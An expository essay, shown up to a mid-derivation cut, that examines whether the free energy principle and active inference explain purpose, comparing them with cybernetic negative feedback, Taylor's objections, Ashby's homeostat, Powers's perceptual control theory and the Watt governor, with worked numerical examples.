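# Active inference and the free energy principle as an account of purpose

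## What the free energy principle says about purpose

The free energy principle is the mathematical claim that any system that persists apart from its surroundings can be described as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. *The Free Energy Principle*, an encyclopedia entry (Ramstead, 2024), lists later applications to immune systems, the growth of bodies, evolution, the spread of information on social networks, and robotics. Active inference, developed alongside the principle, is a family of models in which perception and action both minimize free energy. Some advocates also think that the two together explain what it is for a system to have a purpose, that is, to act for the sake of an end.

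Teleology is the explanation of behaviour by the end it serves, as when we say that a swallow flies south in order to spend the winter somewhere warm. The warm winter cannot cause the flight, because it is still weeks away and causes come before their effects. The swallow may even die over the sea and never reach the warmth, but the explanation of its flight would be just as good. Something that already exists, in the bird or in its history, must therefore cause the flight, and a theory of purpose is a proposal about what that is.

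One proposed explanation of purpose is negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and a goal state drives action that shrinks the gap. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow put it forward in 1943, at the start of the movement that became cybernetics. A thermostat set to 20 degrees stores its goal in the position of a dial. The dial setting and the thermometer reading both exist in the present, and the difference between them switches the heater on.

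Another is internal search, in which a system generates candidate plans, evaluates them and picks one. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested, also in 1943, that the brain carries a small-scale model of its surroundings and tries out actions in that model before taking them. On this view, a present prediction of the future guides action. Search can do things that simple feedback cannot, such as choosing a detour that initially leads away from the goal. It also requires more machinery, because the system must contain alternatives and something that compares them.

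In the free energy account, a third proposal, a purposive system predicts its own observations, some of these predictions encode its preferences, and it acts to make them come true. Preferred observations are those with high prior probability under the system's model of the world, so they act as goals. Proponents acknowledge the account's debt to cybernetics. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, describe the cybernetic loop of desired state, discrepancy and correction, and remark that the discrepancy is now called prediction error.

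Active inference theorists intend this third answer to include the other two. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), Friston, Salvatori and colleagues class a thermostat as merely reactive because it realizes a set point without anticipating anything. They use two other terms in narrow technical senses. "Sentient" systems choose among actions by their predicted consequences, as insects might, and "intentional" systems work backwards from an intended goal, as mammals might. The same mathematical vocabulary describes all three kinds of system. Either it identifies what purposive systems have in common, or it is loose enough to fit anything. Both suspicions are reasonable, but seeing why takes some mathematics.

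### Surprise and its upper bound

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. It consists of a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation given each hidden state. In this literature, "belief" means only a probability distribution, as Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Bayesian Mechanics*. Such a belief need not be conscious or even expressible in words.

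Take a lizard on a rock. It may be in the sun or in the shade, and all it has to go on is whether its skin is warm or cold. Suppose its generative model puts the prior probability of sun at 0.8 and of shade at 0.2. Cold skin has probability 0.1 in the sun and 0.9 in the shade. Now its skin is cold. The probability of that observation under the model is

p(cold) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under a generative model. Here it is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Surprise in this sense does not depend on what an organism feels. In an example from Pezzulo and colleagues, being out of water is a surprising state for a fish because fish that survive are rarely found there.

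With two hidden states anyone can work out the surprise by hand. With thirty hidden variables, each of which is either on or off, the same sum has more than a billion terms. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), a mathematical review, adds that an organism in general has no way of knowing how surprising events are distributed, which is why the theory has it minimize a tractable stand-in. The stand-in is variational free energy:

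F = KL(q(s) || p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation, p(s) is the prior, p(o|s) is the likelihood, and q(s) is the system's current beliefs about the hidden state. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they match and never negative. E_q is an average weighted by current beliefs. The first term thus grows as beliefs move away from the prior, and the second grows as they make the observation less probable.

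The lizard's options look like this, in nats, with rounding:

| Skin | Belief in sun / shade | Departure from prior | Failure to explain | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.80 / 0.20 (unchanged) | 0 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Cold | 0 / 1 (certain of shade) | 1.61 | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Cold | 0.31 / 0.69 (Bayes' rule) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| Warm | 0.80 / 0.20 (unchanged) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Warm | 0.97 / 0.03 (Bayes' rule) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

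If the lizard ignores its cold skin and keeps its prior beliefs, F is 1.86. If it becomes certain that it is in the shade, its new belief explains the cold very well, but the large departure from the prior raises F. F is lowest between these extremes, at the beliefs given by Bayes' rule, where it equals the surprise.

This is no accident of the numbers. The product p(o|s)p(s) equals p(s|o)p(o), and with that substitution the formula becomes

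F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o).

The last term is the surprise. The first now measures how far current beliefs are from the Bayesian posterior, p(s|o), which is what a perfect reasoner would believe given this prior and this observation. Since a divergence is never negative, F is never less than surprise, and the two are equal only when beliefs are exactly Bayesian. For the lizard that ignored the cold, F exceeded surprise by about half a nat. A system, or a programmer, can lower F by making small adjustments to q without computing the posterior, which makes F useful in statistics and machine learning.

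Later claims depend on this algebra, so it needs two cautions. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, point out that one could design many other error measures with their minimum in the same place, so a lizard's ending up with Bayesian beliefs doesn't show that it minimized F. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that surprise can equal the minimized free energy without any physical system performing Bayesian inference. The equality holds mathematically for any model and any observation, whether or not anything in the lizard's head computes it.

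Variational free energy is also distinct from thermodynamic free energy, which measures the most work a physical system can do at constant temperature and volume. Both have the form of an energy term minus an entropy term, but variational free energy is a score for beliefs given data and is measured in nats rather than joules.

### Acting to change the observation

While the lizard's skin stays cold, revising its beliefs cannot bring F below 1.35, because that does not change the surprise. The other way to lower F is to get a different observation. Suppose the lizard crawls a metre to the left, into the sun, and its skin warms up. The probability of warm skin under the model is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the surprise falls to 0.30, and F falls to the same value once the lizard updates its beliefs. Pezzulo and colleagues likewise describe perception as changing the predictions to fit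 the data, and action as changing the data to fit the predictions.

The calculation tacitly scores warm skin against the original prior, in which sun has probability 0.8. After feeling the cold, an ordinary forecaster would instead carry forward the updated beliefs, 0.31 for sun and 0.69 for shade. If the lizard stayed where it was, those beliefs would give a second cold reading a probability of 0.65. Cold would then carry a surprise of 0.42 and warmth a surprise of 1.06, so a lizard trying to avoid surprise would do best to stay in the shade. The mathematics yields basking only if the 0.8 stays fixed despite the evidence. The 0.8 then works as a preference rather than a forecast, and critics of active inference dispute this double use of prior belief.

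In the theory, precision represents how firmly an expectation is held. It is the inverse of variance, and it sets the weight of a prediction error. Suppose the lizard's model puts its body temperature at 30 degrees with a variance of 4, while a sensor with a variance of 1 reads 24. The precisions are 0.25 and 1. When all the distributions are bell-shaped and the precisions are fixed, minimizing F over estimates of the temperature amounts to minimizing the sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision. The best estimate here is 25.2 degrees, which is closer to the sensor reading than to the expectation. If the sensor's variance were 16, the best estimate would be 28.8 degrees, which is closer to the expectation.

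Precision therefore helps determine whether error is reduced by revising the belief or by changing the world. An expectation of very high precision hardly changes in response to evidence, so the remaining error can shrink only through action. Here the free energy account comes closest to the thermostat, because a precise expectation of 30 degrees, together with some means of acting on the error, is a set point.

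### The principle, the models and the thesis about purpose

People who write about the free energy principle often switch between quite different kinds of claims. The philosophers Colombo and Wright note that it has been called a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. These labels conflict, since a natural law could turn out to be false and an imperative can be disobeyed, while neither is possible with a theorem. At least three claims need to be separated.

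The free energy principle itself is a general mathematical claim about systems that keep returning to a characteristic set of states despite random disturbance. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, describe such a system with a probability distribution over its states. The negative logarithm of that distribution, called surprise, forms a landscape with valleys where the system usually is. The system's motion splits into a part that runs downhill, towards lower surprise, and a part that circles along the contours (plus a correction term). If a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, also separates inside from outside, one can read the inside as carrying beliefs about the outside.

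The probability landscape in that argument records where the system tends to be, and the result is that the system tends to go there. Nobody gave the system a goal. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the principle "(almost) tautological" and comparing it to the principle of least action in physics, which is no guide to throwing a ball. Ramstead likewise says that things, including rocks and trees, will look to an outside observer as if they minimize surprise. This is an as-if description, which fits a system's behaviour without implying that the parts of the description exist inside the system. Gottwald and Braun contrast it with a mechanistic reading, in which the steps of the calculation represent what the system does when it reaches a decision.

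Active inference models make more specific claims than the free energy principle does. To model a rat in a maze or a dish of neurons, for example, a researcher has to specify the hidden states, prior, likelihood and precisions. Friston and colleagues hold that choosing a specific generative model means adopting a specific, falsifiable theory. That seems right, but a failed model refutes only itself. The principle is unaffected whether the model succeeds or fails, just as a wrong weather forecast doesn't refute calculus, and the modeller can try another prior.

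The thesis about purpose is that acting for an end consists in minimizing free energy relative to preferred observations. This goes beyond both the theorem and the models. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues come close to the thesis when they say the mathematics has an "implicit teleology" because self-organization can be described in terms of planning, purpose and intentions. But the theorem could be sound without stones having purposes. A model could also predict a rat's every turn even if the rat's purpose lay in something else, such as an internal search that some other mathematics describes equally well.

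The principle's breadth, which its advocates count as a strength, is awkward for the thesis. Ramstead and colleagues accept that the principle applies even to stones, over a suitable timescale, and conclude that it cannot distinguish the living from the non-living or the conscious from the non-conscious. By the same reasoning, it cannot distinguish purposive systems from others. A defender of the thesis therefore has to add something, usually a requirement that the system's generative model include the future consequences of its own actions. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues use this requirement to draw a "bright line" between reactive and sentient behaviour. The line is sensible, but it separates an insect from a thermostat by whether the model includes those consequences, rather than by whether the system minimizes free energy. Someone still has to show that such a model exists in the insect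 and not only in the modeller's equations.

### Three questions for any case

Whether the thesis explains anything has to be judged separately for each system, and the answers to three questions settle most cases. The questions apply equally to a lizard, a homing torpedo and a trained neural network.

A person sets a thermostat's goal by turning the dial. The lizard's 0.8 might represent something that natural selection built into its nervous system, in which case researchers could hope to find it there by dissection or experiment. Or a modeller might have estimated 0.8 by watching where the lizard spends its days. In that case, saying that the lizard basks because it expects to be in the sun only restates the observation that it basks.

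If the modeller can choose any prior, the description will fit whatever the lizard does. A second lizard that lies under a stone all day also minimizes surprise if the modeller gives it a prior of 0.8 for shade. So does a lizard that wanders at random, given a flat enough distribution. The description can fail only if the modeller fixes the generative model before seeing the behaviour it is meant to account for, or estimates it from one set of data and tests it on another. At least some advocates accept this standard, since Ramstead grants that the principle itself can't be empirically refuted and holds that specific generative models are what can be tested.

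The free energy model justifies its added complexity only where its predictions differ from those of a simpler description. For a lizard on a rock, the rule "Crawl towards the light when the skin is below 30 degrees" has one number in it and may forecast every movement that the model does. The two differ, for example, in how they treat precision. If an experimenter made the lizard's temperature sense less reliable, the model predicts that the animal would rely more on its prior, while the fixed rule predicts that it would respond to the reading as before. Confirming the model's prediction would still not rule out an ordinary Bayesian decision-maker, which keeps its beliefs separate from its preferences and would also discount a noisy sensor. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports the complaint that active inference's predictions differ too little from those of other theories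 to count as falsifiable, along with recent attempts to find experiments that would distinguish them.

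## The target-seeking torpedo: purpose as negative feedback

An acoustic homing torpedo has underwater microphones on both sides of its body. When a ship's propellers sound louder on the left, a circuit turns the rudder to the left, and the torpedo swings round until both sides pick up the same volume. If the ship turns away, the volumes become unequal and the rudder moves again. To anyone watching, the torpedo is chasing the ship. The current difference in volume causes each turn. The future collision does not cause the chase, just as the warm winter does not cause the swallow's flight.

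Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as their example of an intrinsically purposeful machine. Their seven-page paper has no equations and grew out of war work, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as action that narrows the gap between how things are and how someone intends them to be. Rosenblueth, a physiologist, contributed the idea that one analysis could cover both machines and animals.

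### Sorting behaviour from the outside

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving the object's internal structure to a separate "functional" method of study. It defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition is so broad that the argument depends on how the paper subdivides it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers but gets its energy from air currents.

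Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and purposeless otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A roulette wheel fails the test because its makers designed it to have no such condition. A clock also fails because, although somebody made it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, its hands aren't heading for any particular final position. A gun can serve a purpose, but a person can also fire it at random, so the goal belongs to the shooter. These examples distinguish a purpose that people have for a thing from a purpose in the thing's own behaviour, and the authors claim that the torpedo has the second kind.

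The words "may be interpreted" are a weak basis for a definition of purpose. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but defends the concept by appeal to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. The paper calls this purpose a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. It therefore contains two standards. By the first, a thing has a purpose if an observer can describe it that way, while by the second, something in the body makes that description right or wrong. Looking only at inputs and outputs can establish purpose by the first standard, but the example of the glass appeals to the second.

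Next they divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal guide it as it happens. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct, so it is purposeful but without feedback. The torpedo corrects its course continuously. Yet they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025), a history and critique of such accounts, suggests that their paper uses "feedback" in two ways, both for a signal from the frog that starts the strike and for signals from the ship that keep modifying the torpedo's course.

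Some feedback involves prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Suppose the mouse is 6 metres north of the cat and runs east at 2 metres a second, while the cat runs at 4. If the cat always ran straight at the mouse, it would follow a curve and catch it after 2 seconds. If it headed 30 degrees east of north, it would catch the mouse after about 1.7. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts this as first-order prediction, since the cat extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both target and stone, and using a sling or a bow requires still higher orders. The paper speculates that a rat or a dog cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

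The senses also limit prediction. On their account, a bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because smell indicates only how far away the source is. In this scheme prediction improves some kinds of feedback, but much purposeful behaviour does not need it. Active inference instead makes prediction basic to purpose, because it treats every goal as a prediction.

### When correction goes wrong

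Negative feedback needs the right amount of correction as well as the right direction. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that once a second the torpedo measures the angle between its heading and the ship, and turns by k times that angle. The number k is the gain. If the ship stays put, the error after each turn is

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

Starting from 40 degrees, the error runs as follows:

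| Gain k | Start | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 40 | −20 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 2.2 | 40 | −48 | 58 | −69 | 83 |

With a gain of 0.5 the torpedo settles smoothly, and with 1.5 it overshoots but still settles. Above 2, each correction is in the right direction but overshoots so far that the error grows. Delays in the circuit can also make the error grow at lower gains.

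Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the patient swings it more and more widely as it gets nearer, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They argued by analogy and reported no experiment. Still, this is the best argument in the paper, because it ties purpose to a mechanism that can break in a characteristic way, and a physiologist could show that the proposal was wrong.

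### Teleology without final causes

After classifying behaviour, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow restrict the word "teleological" to purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The error that controls the behaviour is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". This definition drops the final cause, an end that brings about the steps leading to it. In their view, scientists had been right to reject such causes but had discarded the useful concept of purpose with them. Teleology in the new sense is compatible with determinism, and its opposite is behaviour without feedback.

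They go further and say that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". That is hard to reconcile with the torpedo, where the error signal plainly moves the rudder. Nahas favours one of several readings, in which cause and purpose belong to different methods of study. An engineer who opens the torpedo finds causes, while an observer who tracks its course finds a purpose. If Nahas is right, the paper explains less than its admirers have supposed. It offers a way of classifying behaviour, and the mechanical explanation people remember it for belongs to the engineer's method, which its authors treated as separate.

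### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, went through Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definitions one by one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noticed that a perfectly static object exhibits "behaviour" in their sense if other things move around it. He also noticed that their definition of a goal depends on "correlation", a word they use only once and never define.

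If a goal is just a final condition in which an object stands in a definite relation to something else, far too many things have goals. A clockwork mouse that runs across a floor and stops against a table leg supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to another object, so an observer may interpret the leg as its goal. Taylor's own example was a magnetic compass needle, which swings back to north whenever someone pushes it aside.

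He also argued that the definition leaves out clear cases of purpose. King Arthur's knights sought the Holy Grail, but a knight cannot be correlated in time or space with an object that does not exist. As Nahas reports the argument, a developing organism also cannot be correlated with an adult form that does not exist yet. Even the torpedo is a problem for the definition, because its goal is surely the destruction of the ship, not the ship itself.

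Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking with some irritation that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. Their most memorable argument is a thought experiment in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter in Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*). But they assume the "clear purpose" from the start, and a critic who doubts that the automatic car has one will not accept that assumption.

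They conceded the point about the compass. They classed the needle's movement as passive, but said it seemed desirable to regard it as purposeful, with the resting position as its goal. They revised their scheme to include passive purpose, which also admitted a weighted roulette wheel. This weakened their account, because a requirement of activity would at least have excluded the needle, which only releases the energy that the push put in.

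In the final reply, Taylor accepted the complaint that he had criticized their account without offering one of his own. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires some future thing and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about, an idea he credited to Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. Desires and beliefs can be about things that do not exist, so the knights' search is no problem for this account. He repeated his doubt that anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He also pointed out that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples.

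Taylor's proposal also has a weakness, because he used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If belief requires so little, it is not obvious why a well-made machine could not have beliefs.

### Which objections survive

Taylor was right that the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour covers the clockwork mouse, and the reply to him made the definition looser. Negative feedback itself is harder to dismiss. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thinks the compass is a misleading example because the magnetic field wholly determines where the needle comes to rest. A feedback device has an internal reference value, which the needle lacks, and responds to the relation between that value and an incoming signal. Two thermostats in a room at 18 degrees will do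 opposite things if one is set to 16 and the other to 20.

A reference value also explains how a knight can search for a Grail that may not exist. He can carry a representation of it and compare it with what he finds in each chapel. Similarly, a torpedo that homes on a noisy decoy is working correctly. Its circuit balances sounds, and it steers toward ships only because they usually make those sounds. Taylor was therefore right that the goal cannot be an object in the environment. But his torpedo example seems to count against him. Nothing in the steering circuit represents the destruction of a ship, and the purpose of destroying ships therefore belongs to the navy.

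These repairs appeal to a reference value, which requires saying something about the inside of the system. The 1943 classification was meant to work without that. Its wording "may be interpreted" therefore has to be replaced with a claim about mechanism.

Nahas raises a more radical objection, drawn from the philosopher Hans Jonas and other continental critics of cybernetics. An artifact has a purpose only because somebody made it or uses it. That kind of purpose depends on a being that has purposes of its own, so no machine could serve as a model of what it is to have a purpose. Jonas compared a ship steered by a pilot with the same ship under automatic control. In the first case we readily attribute the purpose to the pilot, even if the pilot relies on mechanical instruments, and replacing the pilot with a mechanism doesn't give the ship a goal of its own.

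This seems right for the torpedo. Engineers built the circuit to balance the sounds because the navy wanted ships sunk. But that doesn't show that feedback leaves out what matters in a lizard, because no one with a purpose of their own set the lizard's reference values. A defender of cybernetics needs to explain how a goal can arise in a system without a designer, and Ashby had the beginnings of an explanation.

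### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished a machine called the homeostat, which he discussed in his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). It consisted of four identical units. Each had a pivoted needle whose position determined the electric current the unit sent to the other three, so a push on any needle disturbed them all. The needles returned to the centre if the connections happened to suit one another, and otherwise ran off towards the ends of their range.

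When a needle strayed beyond a fixed limit, a second mechanism changed its unit's connections. A stepping switch moved to the next of 25 positions, each with different settings that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four units' switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and the stepping continued until a combination brought every needle back within bounds. If Ashby reversed a connection or tied two needles together, the homeostat would usually find a new stable arrangement after more switching.

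The needles stood for what Ashby called essential variables, the quantities an organism must keep within limits to stay alive, such as body temperature and blood sugar. An ordinary feedback loop corrects small disturbances, and a slower loop rearranges the first one only when the essential variables go outside their limits. Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability. The torpedo has no slower loop, so if a technician swapped its left and right microphones, it would keep turning away from ships until its battery ran down.

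Ashby chose the limits on the homeostat, so its goals came from its designer, as the torpedo's did. But a mammal dies if its blood sugar falls far enough, whatever anyone intends, and this gives a reason for treating some variables as goals that does not depend on an observer's choice. The reason is not conclusive. Von Glasersfeld warns against describing such regulation as an ingenious invention of evolution, since on Darwin's theory it results from chance mutations that made their bearers fitter. That explains why the limits exist without showing that the animal keeps within them for a purpose. The homeostat also has no foresight. It has to fail before it changes, and then it changes at random, so it is poorly suited to learning about dangers such as cliffs, where the first failure can be fatal.

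### Powers and the control of perception

William T. Powers took up the other unfinished question: what exactly a feedback system controls. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that organisms vary their behaviour to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. In *Quantitative analysis of purposive systems* (1978), he blamed psychologists' failure to make good use of cybernetics on several blunders, including dismissing control theory as a mere machine analogy and failing to describe control from the point of view of the behaving system.

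One of his examples, in the computing magazine Byte (1979), is an experienced driver on a straight road on a gusty March day. Let p be the car's position in the lane as the driver perceives it, r the position the driver wants, d the displacement that the wind would cause by itself, and o the displacement due to steering. A simple control system then obeys two equations at once:

p = o + d
o = G(r − p)

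The first describes the car and the second the driver, who steers in proportion to the error, with gain G. Solving them together gives

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)
o = G(r − d) / (1 + G).

Suppose the gain is 50, the driver wants the centre of the lane (r = 0), and the wind alone would push the car 1 metre to the right. The car ends up 2 centimetres right of centre, because steering moves it 98 centimetres to the left. The error does not grow as it did with a gain of 2.2 in the torpedo's table, because the equations describe where the car settles and assume that the driver corrects smoothly rather than in one-second jumps.

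The solution explains why a psychologist could easily misread the driver's behavior. The steering is nearly a mirror image of the wind, so someone who recorded only those two would conclude that wind is the stimulus and steering the response. But a driver with the windows shut may not sense the wind at all. The driver does sense and control the car's position, which is easy to overlook because it hardly varies. If the driver decides to change lanes, r changes, and the same gust goes with a different movement of the wheel. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin extends this criticism to neuroscience, where the standard analysis assumes that causes run only from input to output, even though steering and position affect each other in a closed loop.

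Powers also proposed a test, which is the best available answer to the objection that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. The observer guesses which variable the system controls, pushes on it, and works out how far it should move if only ordinary physical forces opposed the push. If it moves much less than that, and the resistance disappears when the system can no longer sense the variable, the guess was probably right. When the clockwork mouse is turned aside, it continues in the new direction, so the table leg was never its goal. A compass needle resists a push, but only by the amount expected from the magnetic field, so it also fails the test. When the torpedo is turned off course, its rudder brings it back. Removing the explosive makes no difference to the steering, which supports the conclusion that destruction is the navy's goal rather than the torpedo's.

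The test still depends partly on an observer, who must decide what counts as the system and what counts as the "ordinary" forces acting on it. If the torpedo's circuits were counted among those forces, its course would be exactly as predictable as the needle's. But once observers have drawn the boundary, they can be wrong about the goal, which was impossible under the 1943 definition.

Powers claimed that the mechanism of behaviour is capable of "inner purposes in the full humanistic sense", in a passage from his book that IAPCT's *William T. Powers* reproduces. The case is stronger for holding a car in its lane than for deciding where to drive. He thought that higher control systems set the reference values of lower ones, so that wanting to reach the office sets the lane position, which sets the angle of the wheel. At the top of the hierarchy, where no higher system could set the reference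 values, he relied on innate variables and a process of trial-and-error reorganization much like Ashby's.

### From the torpedo to active inference

*The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, makes the fullest argument that active inference descends from cybernetics. Seth starts his history of the predictive brain with Ashby and the need to keep essential variables within bounds. Such histories usually start with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist who treated perception as unconscious inference. Seth argues that organisms perceive because perception helps them regulate themselves, and that the brain's predictions about the heart and gut matter at least as much as those about the outside world. He also includes in this history the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby (1970), which links successful regulation to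 having a model of what one regulates.

Friston's 2010 review of the free energy principle, in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, cites a 1947 paper by Ashby on self-organizing systems when it introduces the idea that living things maintain their form in a changing environment. The citation acknowledges Ashby as a predecessor but doesn't show how much Friston took from him. Still, the structure is recognizably similar. Ashby's essential variables reappear in Friston's account as the characteristic states to which an organism keeps returning. As in Powers's theory, action serves to bring sensory input into line with something inside the system.

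Active inference makes the goal a matter of degree. Ashby's limits are all or nothing, so a homeostat responds the same way to a needle at the centre and one just short of the limit. If a model's preferred body temperature has a mean of 37 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 38 is 2 nats more surprising than one of 37, and a reading of 39 is 8 nats more surprising. Precision also lets the system rely less on a bad sensor, whereas the torpedo gives its microphones the same weight in a storm as in a calm. The generative model lets the system act on states that its sensors do not measure directly. The cat already does some of this when it extrapolates the mouse's path, so active inference is new less for its use of prediction than for combining perception, prediction and goals in one probability model.

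It is less clear whether that last step is an improvement. Powers's reference value specifies what the system should perceive, and no evidence counts against it. Taylor likewise kept desire and belief apart. Active inference represents both as probabilities in the same model, so a lizard could stay in the shade because it has come to expect shade.

The free energy principle also covers more than the older theory. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted a class of purposeful things that excluded clocks and roulette wheels, and Taylor's criticism was damaging because their definition still included things they meant to leave out. The free energy principle makes no such attempt at exclusion and covers even stones. A compass needle was an awkward counterexample in 1950, but it is now just another system that the mathematics describes.

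## The Watt governor: a feedback device rewritten as prediction

In 2020, three researchers wrote out a generative model for the flyball governor of a steam engine and derived the governor's motion from it. This is more informative than merely asserting that the free energy mathematics covers a device as simple as a compass needle.

A steam engine that drives a row of looms slows down when someone connects another loom, which disturbs the weaving on the others. James Watt's solution, borrowed from windmills, was a vertical spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at its end, and the balls swing outwards and upwards as the spindle speeds up. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms close it and falling arms open it. When the extra loom slows the engine, the arms drop, more steam flows in, and the engine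 recovers most of its speed.

### Control without representation

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this device the standard example of control without representation in a 1995 article, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* Most cognitive scientists then assumed that intelligent behaviour consists of computing with internal symbols that stand for things in the world. Van Gelder imagined a governor built on that assumption. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change required, work out how far to turn the valve, turn it and start again. The parts of Watt's governor instead push on one another continuously, without measuring or calculating anything. Van Gelder suggested that minds might work in a similar way, in which case differential equations would describe them better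 than programs do.

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the arm angle does stand in for the engine's speed. A speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn it into an angle that a linkage could use. Van Gelder had objected that the arms lag behind the speed whenever it is changing, so the two do not correlate properly. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or wrong and still be a representation. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the angle and the speed determine each other at every moment, a relation he thought too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel saw no reason a stand-in could not affect what it stands for. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) attributes much of the remaining discomfort to the way the governor's parts all act on one another by force.

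Bechtel has the stronger argument, and I think most engineers would agree, but a stand-in for the current speed is much less than a generative model.

 A generative model would also have to include an expectation about how the hidden causes of the arm's motion behave, and a target.

### The engine near equilibrium

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, start from the textbook mechanics. Let ω be the engine's speed and ψ the angle between each arm and the spindle. The engine obeys

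I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G.

Here I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change its speed, and G is the torque the load exerts against the engine. The steam supplies a torque k cos ψ, where k is a constant. This torque is greatest when the arms hang straight down and the valve is fully open. The engine settles when the two torques balance, at an angle ψ₀ where cos ψ₀ = G/k.

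A separate equation describes how centrifugal force, gravity and friction move the arms. At equilibrium it gives

(nω₀)² = g / (l cos ψ₀),

where nω₀ is the spindle's speed, n is the gear ratio, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms. Suppose the arms are 30 centimetres long and the load torque is half of k. The arms then settle at 60 degrees, with the spindle turning 77 times a minute. If new looms raise the load by a fifth, the arms settle at 53 degrees and the spindle at 70 turns a minute. The governor therefore limits the loss of speed without preventing it.

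For small disturbances, write Δψ for the arm's distance from ψ₀ and Δω for the engine's departure from ω₀. The engine equation simplifies to

dΔω/dt = −sin ψ₀ (k/I) Δψ.

If the governor's arms are slightly too high, the engine slows at a rate proportional to the excess. Baltieri and colleagues set out to rederive the equation for this relationship from free energy minimization.

### A generative model for the governor

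Their generative model has two lines:

ψ = x + z
dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

In the first line, the observed arm angle equals a hidden state x plus measurement noise z. In the second, the hidden state moves towards the target angle ψ₀ at a rate set by α, with random disturbances w. The model leaves out steam, valves and gravity. An agent that believed this model would expect the arms to return to ψ₀ on their own.

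Assume that both kinds of noise are bell-shaped, and let μ be the agent's best estimate of x. Apart from a constant, the free energy is then

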